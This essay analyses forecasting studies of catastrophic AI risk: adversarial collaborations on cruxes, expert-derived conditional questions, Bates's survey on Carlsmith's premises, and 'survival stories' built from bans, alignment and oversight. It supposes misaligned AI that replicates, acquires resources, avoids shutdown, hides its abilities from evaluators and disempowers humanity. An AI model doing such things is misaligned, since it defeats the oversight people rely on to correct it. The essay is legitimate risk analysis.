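The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics had little influence on these changes. Three of the six said that politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than before. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another went from 21% to 18% and acknowledged leaving regulation out of the original estimate, a large omission because the forecast depends on what people do. A fourth participant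 went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that leaves people alive for a time, but that isn't a reason to expect people to stay in control.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. A few of their reasons were about how people would behave. One sceptic raised their forecast slightly, partly because AI might become so useful that people would not keep it out of risky settings. Another became less worried because they expected regulation to hold the technology back.

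By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence in one place and "strong" evidence in another that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement. "Moderate" seems right, because a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

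Such small shifts in belief are not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, while the participants in the AI study had only arguments and two months of news.

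### How to score a crux

An event can be a poor crux because it is too unlikely, or because it would make no difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these two considerations in a measure called the value of information. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the event in the crux. Then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(no C) × D(P(U given no C), P(U)).

D measures how far a new forecast q is from the old forecast p:

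D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Like odds, this measure gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100% than percentage points would. A question gets the highest possible score if its answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe happens, and other scores can be given as a percentage of that maximum.

Even sizeable updates can produce small percentages on this measure. In one of the study's examples, a forecaster puts the catastrophe at 20% and the crux event at 35%. The forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28% if the event happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. That question scores only about 2% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's single best question and found a median score of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

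The concerned group's best cruxes for 2030 included a war between major powers, but most were about alignment: whether alignment researchers would become less worried, whether anyone would find a theoretical solution, and whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in leading models. The sceptics' list instead included new technologies able to cause extinction, an AI swinging an election on its own initiative, and developers having to shut down a system that had sought power.

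The sceptics' interest in power-seeking is clearer from their comments than from their scores. For the median sceptic, the shutdown question scored just 0.04% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the sample many times to test the rankings and found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

Each group's best crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median forecast would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, and rise to 32% otherwise. (Soares and Nanda, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, are two of the five.) The median sceptic's forecast would not change if the researchers did this. The sceptics' forecast would rise to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster's forecast reached 5%.

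Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. They think participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that convincing evidence had emerged. That is a sensible way to answer, but it doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

### One point out of twenty

The study's best-known result is that resolving one of its strongest cruxes would close only about one point of a roughly twenty-point gap. The crux is whether the organisation now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

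The figure comes from the median pair among the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The study calls this pair Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if evaluators report the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
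| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two probabilities of the finding into one of 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

which is one point less than today's. (They report 1.2 points, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, get a reduction of 5.35%, and apply that percentage to the 22.7 points.)

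Blake's forecast would hardly change whether or not evaluators reported the abilities. If they did, Yael would become more worried, and the gap between the two forecasts would grow by more than seven points. The gap would narrow only if years passed without the finding and Yael became less worried.

The expected one-point narrowing is also a poor measure of how open the two are to evidence, because nobody can coherently expect their own forecast to fall on average. Yael's figures imply an average forecast of 31.5% × 30.5% + 68.5% × 19.4%, or 22.9%, once the answer is known, which is the same as Yael's current forecast. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. It would shrink by 1.8 points using Blake's probability of 15%, and not at all using Yael's 31.5%.

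A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because the current forecast would then have to be higher.

The study also scored each crux separately. Several surprising answers together might move people much further than any single one, but nobody gave forecasts for combinations. So although the participants found no single question for 2030 that they expected to settle much, evidence might still change their minds.

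### What a warning would do to the forecasts

The table gives the median answers on the cruxes closest to the two human steps. All the events have a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about an hour on each question marked with an asterisk and at most ten minutes on each other question. They estimated the chance of each event and the risk if it happened, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk if it did not.

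| Event | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk with / without it | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk with / without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 17% | 32% / 22% |
| Two AI disasters within three years, the second larger | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 9% | 37% / 23% |
| The same two disasters* | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23% |
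| Evaluators find that models can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown* | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 18% |
| The United States requires tests before deployment | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 80% | 21% / 21% |
| The United States adopts at least five of twelve proposed AI policies* | 50% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 36% | 18% / 28% |
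| An international agreement pauses AI research for six months | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 5% | 9% / 22% |

Take the two disasters in the longer version. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second at least 100,000 people or $10 billion. If this happened, the sceptics' median forecast would be thirteen times as high as if it did not. But they give it a chance of one in 400, so it contributes almost nothing to their current estimate:

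0.25% × 1.3% + 99.75% × 0.10% = 0.103%.

The same calculation for the concerned group gives 5% × 17% + 95% × 23.4%, or about 23.1%, so the disasters would lower their estimate of the risk by six points. The concerned group's median is about 200 times the sceptics' before any disaster and would be 13 times as high afterwards. The medians may come from different people, so these calculations are only a rough guide. Still, a catastrophe would apparently bring the groups much closer together, though neither group expects one by 2030.

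An AI disaster that killed 100,000 people could leave worried forecasters less worried, because it would give people a strong reason to act while the systems were evidently still too weak to wipe out humanity. It would also be evidence that AI had become dangerous sooner than many expected, which is a reason for more worry. Participants mostly answered by imagining the whole world in which the disaster had occurred, so their figures combine the effect of this evidence with the effect of people's response.

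The concerned group had not settled which effect was stronger. In the group's ten-minute answers, the disasters raised the median forecast to 37%, but in answers given after about an hour's thought, the disasters lowered it to 17%. Even then, one participant put the chance of catastrophe after the disasters at 90% and another put it at 6%. Participants disagree widely about what a warning would lead to, and Carlsmith's deployment and non-correction steps both depend on that.

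The answers on policy were no steadier. The ten-minute version of the question about the twelve proposals required four of them, and the longer version required five. The sceptics' median nevertheless rose from 15% to 50%, while the concerned group's fell from 65% to 36%, so the sceptics became the group that expected more regulation. The longer version also allowed up to another year, but that can't explain the reversal.

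People also disagreed about what the evaluators' finding would mean. Kim, a sceptic, would rise from 0.02% to 5%, since a system with those abilities could spread like a virus. Ume, in the concerned group, would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system clever enough to pass the tests would probably hide its abilities, so one that displayed them openly would most likely be aligned. Zoe, also concerned, would be a little less worried because the finding would show that evaluators were doing their job. Blake suspected that safety organisations might find what they were looking for.

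Each of these readings has some merit, but together they make the finding a weak test. People could take a positive result to mean that the danger is real, that the system is safe, that the tests work or that the testers are biased, so most of their disagreement could remain after they see it. A more detailed question might help, such as one that specified whether the system had tried to escape without anyone telling it to.

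### Whether people would notice and act

Sceptics put more weight on society's response than the concerned group did. Blake thought humans have a far stronger instinct for collective self-preservation than the other side believed, and that an AI project to make the planet uninhabitable would "hardly go unnoticed and uncontested". Hank expected people to shut AI down if it caused growing harm. James thought AI experts underrated safeguards that are very good but not perfect, and predicted that a bad result from the evaluators would lead people to strengthen those safeguards.

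The concerned participants answered mostly by pointing to incentives. Teshi called the leading laboratories reckless for neglecting simple safety measures they could afford. Riley cited economic, political and academic pressure to keep going whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Zoe argued that countries would find it harder to cooperate if access to the best models became a strategic advantage.

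Neither side did much to test these claims. Teshi's is the easiest to check, since outsiders can sometimes see which precautions a company takes. Blake compared AI with past scares, such as overpopulation and the millennium bug, that turned out less bad than people feared. Those cases are a reason to distrust alarming theories in general. They are weaker evidence that people fix problems, since a scare can also pass because there was never much to fix.

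The sceptics gave a 10% chance to compulsory testing before deployment in the United States, so their optimism probably did not come from expecting governments to act early. Perhaps they thought AI would not look dangerous enough by 2030 to prompt a law, but they could still have trusted people to react once a threat was visible. The concerned group gave compulsory testing an 80% chance but thought it would make no difference.

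In a forecast close to the deployment step, participants estimated the chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but people would not deploy it widely, because of a coordinated decision, high costs or some other reason. Powerful AI meant systems better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics' median was 20.4%, against 4% for the concerned group. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that such AI would exist by then, so the sceptics' figure implies a roughly 23% chance that people would not deploy it widely if it existed.

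The groups do disagree about human restraint, but this explains little of the gap between their final forecasts of catastrophe. If people held back in 23% of cases, the risk would fall by about a quarter, while the forecasts differ by a factor of about 170. Most of the gap must come from what the groups expect after deployment, including whether AI systems would want to harm people, whether anyone could stop them, and whether it is possible to kill everybody.

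### Broader harms and a longer future

The groups look much closer on a wider question. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes caused by AI, or by people using AI, over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group's median implies a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics' median implies 30%.

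This involves two changes, a broader set of harms and a longer period, and they have different effects. The table separates them.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 170 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of them within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

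Broadening the harms removes most of the difference in ratio but makes the difference in points larger. Lengthening the period then brings the groups closer on both measures. The concerned group expects nearly all of the danger before 2100. The sceptics give 12% to the following century and 20% to the eight centuries after that. (With the 7.6% before 2100, these medians add up to about 40% rather than 30%, which is another reminder that medians need not fit together.)

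Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups partly disagree about timing, and other answers support this. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, although three sceptics answered "never". James said his view would be quite different for the 22nd century or later. Such a sceptic may expect people to have a few more centuries to prepare, without being confident that they could correct a powerful misaligned system.

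The two groups agree less than the totals suggest, though, because the totals include a surveillance state that humans build on purpose, which doesn't involve losing control of AI. The sceptics gave 4% to deliberate harm of that kind by 2100 and about 0.02% to an AI that intentionally causes extinction. The concerned group gave 2% to the first and 12% to the second. Two people could therefore agree on the thousand-year total and still disagree completely about misaligned power-seeking.

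### Asking experts for better questions

The participants may have looked for cruxes in the wrong way. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and most then described a series of increasingly strong warning signs, usually at three dates. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier sign had appeared. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

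The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them officially superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. For 2030, the interview questions were on average about nine times as informative as the platform questions. This is a fair test of the interviews but an easy one to pass, because the platforms had not chosen their questions to inform forecasts of extinction.

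Three of the five best questions were about warnings or power-seeking:

| Question | Share of the maximum score |
| --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (2050) | 6.3% |
| AI systems take basic rights or resources from part of a country's population (2030) | 3.6% |
| Developers have to try to disable an AI system after it seeks power (2050) | 1.6% |

The top question may have scored so well because it is the only one of the three that combines a warning with a failure to respond. Deaths alone could lead to strict controls or to nothing, as the earlier participants' conflicting answers showed, but a feeble response to those deaths would rule out the reassuring interpretation. A popular platform question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13%, so these forecasters apparently expected to learn more from seeing how people handled a disaster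 than from seeing those restrictions adopted.

An invented example shows how large an update such a score can represent. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% and the chance of the deaths and feeble response at 5%. If the event would raise the extinction forecast to 3.3%, nearly seven times its original level, and its absence would lower it to 0.35%, the question scores a little over 6%. Other combinations would give the same score, because the measure reflects the size of the expected change and not its direction.

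The question about taking rights away covers, for example, AI systems that freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. It is more relevant to deployment than most of the cruxes in either study, because its answer would show what institutions had let AI do.

The shutdown question is a flawed measure of human conduct because it resolves "yes" only if developers try to disable the system. If developers noticed a system seeking power but kept it running, the answer would be "no", although that would be a much worse sign about people. A "yes" also doesn't show whether the attempt worked. The version in the adversarial collaboration has the same problem.

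Of the 21 experts who supplied the ideas, 13 already put the probability of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. McCaslin and colleagues found them through recommendations from funders and acquaintances and did not try to make the group representative. Each score in the table is an average over at most eight people, so one person with an unusually large planned update could raise it a lot. Some of the forecasting also took a minute or less per question.

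### Planned updates and real ones

Both studies mainly recorded what people said they would think later. The adversarial collaboration allows a small check on those predictions, because attention to AI risk grew while it was under way. Concerned participants had often said that particular policies would barely affect their forecasts, but three of them, including the one who went from 60% to 30%, then became less worried because of the growing attention. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as inconsistent.

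It may be less so than it looks. When a law passes that someone already expected, they learn little from it, whereas one of the three said that the public reaction had exceeded fairly high expectations. But that does not explain why the median concerned participant, who thought compulsory testing was 80% likely, would have been no more worried if it were never introduced. People seem to be poor at predicting how political events will affect them, and here they responded more than they had planned to.

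The sceptics have had less chance to show whether they would follow their plans. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the sceptics' resistance to a difference in worldview, saying that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. Some readers of the institute's summary were not convinced. One asked whether the concerned group also trusted such arguments on other subjects, since otherwise it might be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament. A third replied that if a long argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is a strong reason to doubt it.

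The last point has some force, but the sceptics' own answers weaken it. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold if evaluators found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown, so the argument had at least persuaded them of what to look for. Waiting for a demonstration is reasonable if people will be able to recognise dangerous systems while they can still stop them. But if Soares is right that people may not survive the first unmistakable failure, the evidence might come too late for the sceptics to use it.

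## Estimates that divide the risk differently

Carlsmith's six premises are one way to divide the risk. A 2022 survey used reworded versions of his questions, and its estimate was based on the full spread of answers rather than a single average. More recently, three philosophers started instead with how humanity might survive.

### Carlsmith's steps without the trillion dollars

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone invented AGI. One entry, *Dissolving AI Risk* by Bates, used a survey of 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents volunteered, and people in these communities probably worry about AI more than most, so their average estimates may not match other people's.

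Bates kept the outline of Carlsmith's chain but asked about AGI instead of APS systems, assumed that AGI would exist, and dropped the 2070 deadline. Bates also added a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately orders an AGI to do something catastrophic. In place of the deployment step, Bates asked only whether AGI would gain the power to do a lot of damage, without requiring that the damage happen or that it reach a trillion dollars.

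| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI is exposed to inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
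| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total, when asked for directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the two human steps gives about 49% for the whole group and 65% for the experts. Carlsmith's product is 26%, and the median on Good Judgment's panel was 1.6%.

The new wording probably explains the high answer on the first step, because gaining the power to do damage is much easier than doing a trillion dollars of damage. But it should have lowered the answer on the second, because the system people have to stop may not have harmed anyone yet. The respondents still put the chance that people fail at 57%, against Carlsmith's 40%. The missing deadline and the more capable systems may account for some of the difference, and the choice of respondents for the rest.

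On the step about deliberate misuse, respondents thought on average that there was a 37.5% chance that someone would give an AGI a catastrophic task. This pessimistic answer lowers the total because the total covers only systems that are out of control. If everyone had been sure that nobody would misuse AGI in this way, the six answers would have multiplied to 30%.

Changing only the whole group's answer on the non-correction step, from 57.0% to the experts' 75.9%, raises its total from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6%. Bates overstates the step's effect by attributing almost all of the difference between the two groups to it, but no other step separates them as much. On Good Judgment's panel, by contrast, the self-described experts were about as confident in correction as everyone else. Bates suspects that people who find AI alarming are more likely to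 become experts on it, which would make the experts' higher figures weak evidence that the danger is greater.

### Multiplying a whole spread of answers

Bates used the survey as data for an argument about uncertainty. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 to argue that the absence of visible aliens is not very surprising. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, so the answers usually come from different people. It then multiplies the six answers together, and repeats the process 5,000 times.

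A two-step example shows what happens. Suppose that on each human step, half of a group answers 10% and the other half 90%. The average answer is 50% on both, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. Picking the answers at random gives four equally likely combinations:

| Deployment step | Non-correction step | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

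Three of the four products are below 10%. One low answer makes the whole product low, because a product of probabilities can't be higher than its smallest factor. An estimate with six steps has more chances to include a low answer. In Bates's simulation, about half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

However, the four products in the example still average 25%. If each combination were equally likely to be the true one, the overall chance of disaster would be 25%, even though the spread changes what a typical combination looks like.

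This matters for the essay's best-known figure, a 1.6% risk of catastrophe. That is a geometric mean, a kind of average that very low results pull down a long way. The ordinary average of the same runs is about 9.6%. Bates acknowledges that people could argue about which figure gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the shape of the distribution. For anyone who wants a single probability of catastrophe, the ordinary average is the better choice. (It is lower than the 18.7% in the survey results mainly because the survey's averages were of odds, which give a lot of weight to answers like 99.9%.)

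Picking answers from different people also creates combinations that nobody believes. Suppose that in the two-step example half of the group answered 10% to both questions and the other half answered 90% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% for the first half and 81% for the second, an average of 41%. Mixing answers across the group lowers that average to 25%.

The survey answers show some of this effect. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives an ordinary average of about 17% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%, so the mixing lowered the average risk by nearly half. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. The two human steps probably are correlated, since both depend on the same institutions.

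Answers on the non-correction step clustered around 60% but ranged widely on both sides. Partly for that reason, Bates concluded that research on containing a misaligned AI would do more to clarify whether the risk is high or low than research on any other step. This is a sensible priority, but the simulation gives it only limited support, because it shows the step where disagreement among 42 people most affects the total risk estimate, which may not be the step that is actually most uncertain.

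Bates also combined some of the steps, leaving four instead of six. Very low results became somewhat less common, while the geometric mean hardly changed. This is a useful check on the simulation, but it doesn't test for the multiple-stage fallacy, because Bates formed the combined steps by multiplying answers people had already given. Respondents might have answered differently if the survey had asked about the combined steps directly.

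### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask what would have to happen for humanity to avoid destruction, which is similar to how Lifland had wanted Carlsmith to think about success. The paper describes four possibilities. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful systems did appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity. Failing that, people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

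Each possibility is a layer of protection, and destruction requires all four to fail. To calculate the risk, a person estimates the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies the chances of failure. Cappelen and colleagues made up several outlooks to illustrate the resulting risks. In the table, the column for both human layers shows the chance that a ban fails multiplied by the chance that oversight fails.

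| Outlook | Progress stalls | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Both human layers fail | Humanity destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 48% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 63% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 65.6% |

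Giving each layer a 50% chance of working leaves a 6.25% risk. The moderate optimist's estimates of 25% for the human layers and 6.25% overall are close to Carlsmith's 26% and 5% only by coincidence, because the questions are so different.

A ban and oversight each correspond to more than one of Carlsmith's steps. A ban might come before anyone could deploy a dangerous system, or it might be a correction after a disaster that had already cost more than a trillion dollars. Oversight is closer to the non-correction step, but if people always disabled dangerous systems early, the damage would never reach a trillion dollars, so the deployment step would fail too.

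The order is also different. Carlsmith's deployment step assumes that alignment is hard, but an estimate of the chance of a ban does not. If people would be more willing to ban AI once they knew that nobody could align it, someone could put the chance of a ban at 30% and still be fairly optimistic on Carlsmith's question.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070, and they include terrorists' misuse of AI. By their definition, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population suffers a drastic and lasting fall, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. AI taking political control doesn't count on its own. So if AI permanently ran the world's governments but left people to live much as they liked, humanity would have survived by this definition but lost its power in Carlsmith's sense.

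They argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone gives at most an 80% chance that either a scientific obstacle or a ban keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful. That leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI appears. To put the total risk below 5%, this person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then save humanity.

The arithmetic is right, but 75% is not very hard to reach. Someone could get there by giving alignment a 50% chance of success, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails. A total risk of 1% requires only about a 68% chance of success for each of the four layers. The argument is effective against a risk estimate of one in ten thousand, but much less so against an estimate of 3%.

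Rory Svarc replied that conflict between AI and people need not end in destruction, since countries with conflicting goals often coexist. Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic but pointed out that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which works only between rivals of roughly equal power. People may not be able to deter systems far more capable than themselves. Carlsmith had made much the same reply to Aschenbrenner.

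### Accidents large enough to cause a ban

A ban would work only if leaders believed that AI was extremely dangerous, decided that the danger outweighed the benefits, and got their rivals to stop as well. Cappelen and colleagues think leaders might do this after long public debate, or because AI systems themselves persuaded them. They give most attention to accidents, which could both convince people of the danger and give governments an obvious moment to agree on a ban.

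A larger accident is more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small accident is 80% likely and causes a ban 5% of the time, a serious one is 20% likely and causes a ban 30% of the time, and an enormous one is 2% likely and causes a ban 90% of the time. The small accident then contributes 4 percentage points to the chance of a ban, the serious one 6 and the enormous one 1.8. This calculation separates the chance of a warning from the chance that people act on it, which Carlsmith's deployment step combines. Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate either one.

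The accident's size matters, but AI must also clearly have caused it, and there must be no easy fix. Otherwise people will blame whoever was operating the system, or remove the feature that failed and carry on. Soares had predicted something similar.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that mass unemployment might serve as the warning. If AI replaced workers quickly, the resulting unrest could give politicians a reason to ban further research, so rapid automation might make people safer. Cappelen and colleagues doubted this. They knew of no good example of unrest over jobs leading to a permanent ban on automation, and noted that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law partly inspired by worries about automation. Unrest in one country would also do little to change policy in another.

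Cappelen and colleagues replied that AI becomes harder to withdraw as an economy relies on it more. They thought rapid automation could therefore make people more willing to stop AI but less able to do so, and were unsure which effect would be larger.

Kate Vredenburgh raised the possibility that no accident happens. If the danger builds up slowly, no single year of development may look bad enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues agreed that this is a serious political problem. They said a cautious government should, in principle, take into account that each year of development makes later years harder to prevent, and should stop once the accumulated risk passes some limit. But they accepted that in practice it would be hard to tell when the risk had passed that limit.

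### Oversight for thousands of years

The case against relying on oversight is that every safeguard can fail. A human supervisor may miss something, and a shutdown switch may not work. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even small risks of failure add up over thousands of years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one disastrous failure would be 63% over a thousand years, but only about 4% between 2026 and 2070. Someone could therefore think oversight is unlikely to succeed over thousands of years and still give a very optimistic answer to Carlsmith's non-correction question.

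AI might also help people improve their safeguards, so that the yearly risk falls as systems become more capable. Cappelen and colleagues expect the improvement to be uneven, with periods when a new ability appears before anyone knows how to control it. They also argue that once a system was reliably safe, its developers would take more risk to make it more powerful, perhaps by giving up a little control. This is plausible, but it depends on how regulators and customers react. The argument also does not establish that dangerous periods would be frequent enough to make destruction likely.

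Good oversight could also make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody feels the need to restrict AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

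Whether the technology in this story does more harm than good depends on the size of each effect. Suppose that without it, a ban has a 40% chance of working and oversight has a 30% chance, so both fail 42% of the time. If the technology raises oversight's chance to 50% but lowers the ban's to 20%, both fail 40% of the time, a slight improvement. If it lowers the ban's chance to 10%, both fail 45% of the time. A forecaster who estimated the two layers separately, without considering how one affects the other, could easily miss this tradeoff.

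### Possibilities that nobody listed

Leonard Dung objected that the four stories leave out some ways to survive. For example, many powerful AI systems, most of them misaligned and beyond human control, might prevent one another from taking over. People wouldn't be detecting or disabling anything, so this isn't oversight in the usual sense. Aschenbrenner had described something similar.

Dung argues that adding a category for "other ways to survive" would not solve the problem, because people can't give a sensible probability to scenarios they haven't thought of. A list of ways to survive will therefore tend to overstate the risk. Carlsmith's approach tends to understate it, since it leaves out any catastrophe that does not follow his six premises. Dung proposes using the survival stories as an upper bound and arguments like Carlsmith's as a lower bound. If one person's lower bound is above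 their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

This is a good test of consistency if the person uses the same deadline and definition of catastrophe for both methods. The published versions don't meet that condition.

Cappelen and colleagues were willing to add rival AI systems as a fifth story. They accepted that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that the bound is far too high. They said that if someone lists all the usual reasons a friend might miss a party, the friend probably won't miss it for a reason not on the list. But people know a great deal about why their friends miss parties, and they have never seen a society survive extremely powerful AI. The size of the error depends on how likely the missing story is. A fifth story with a 10% chance of coming true would lower the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 5.6%, and one with a 50% chance would halve it.

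Even a complete list would not settle what estimate to give when one has no idea. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, such a person should put the risk higher than it first appears. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Giving each of the four layers a 50% chance of working gives a risk of 6.25%. But someone with no idea could just as reasonably treat the five possible outcomes (survival through each of the four layers, and destruction) as equally likely. The risk is then 20%, and the layers have chances of working of 20%, 25%, 33% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The second risk is more than three times the first, although neither estimate uses any evidence about AI or how people would respond to it.

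## What real decisions show about deployment and correction

Forecasters can draw on real decisions when judging whether people would deploy misaligned AI and fail to correct it. People have often had to decide whether to use a dangerous technology and whether to restrict it afterwards. Since 2025, AI companies have made several such decisions about their own models. Neither kind of evidence closely matches Carlsmith's premises, because the older technologies could not resist control and the AI failures so far have been small.

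### Restraint and recklessness with older technologies

Carlsmith uses climate change as a reason for pessimism about both deployment and correction. People who burn fossil fuels suffer little of the harm, and a developer could likewise profit from a risk that falls mostly on others, which makes deployment more likely. The slow response to warnings is a reason to doubt correction. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse in 2021. He accepts that harm from AI could be faster, more direct and easier to trace, and that a developer might be among the victims, all of which would help people react. But people might not have decades to make up for a slow start with a misaligned system, as they have had with climate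 change.

Nuclear accidents are a reason for optimism, mainly about deployment. Carlsmith thinks they contributed to a large, perhaps harmful, reduction in nuclear power use in countries like the United States. A frightening but limited failure can evidently stop people from deploying later versions of a technology. But electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead, and every new reactor takes years of costly construction. A company that gave up its best AI model, by contrast, might have no good substitute, and anyone who obtained the model's files could copy them.

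Carlsmith also says that in 1950 he would have predicted a wider spread of nuclear weapons by 2021 than actually happened. This supports a lower estimate for the deployment step, because with fewer owners, it is less likely that one is reckless. But unlike AI systems, bombs earn no money, and making them takes uranium or plutonium that inspectors can look for. Most countries that built nuclear weapons have also kept them, which suggests that governments may not give up powerful AI systems once they rely on them.

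People have declined to clone humans, and Carlsmith attributes this mainly to ethics rather than technical difficulty. This is also a reason to give deployment a lower probability, but a weak one. Cloning a person would bring hardly any profit or military advantage, whereas forecasters are asked about deployment on the assumption that there are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.

Carlsmith uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show how much an unsafe product can cost its maker. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019 (he dates them to 2017), cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A company that expects such losses has good reason to hold back an unsafe system. But Boeing evidently did not expect them, and regulators let the plane keep flying after the first crash. They grounded it worldwide only after the second, less than five months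 later. That correction was quick and complete because airlines knew where every plane was and a grounded plane stays where it is.

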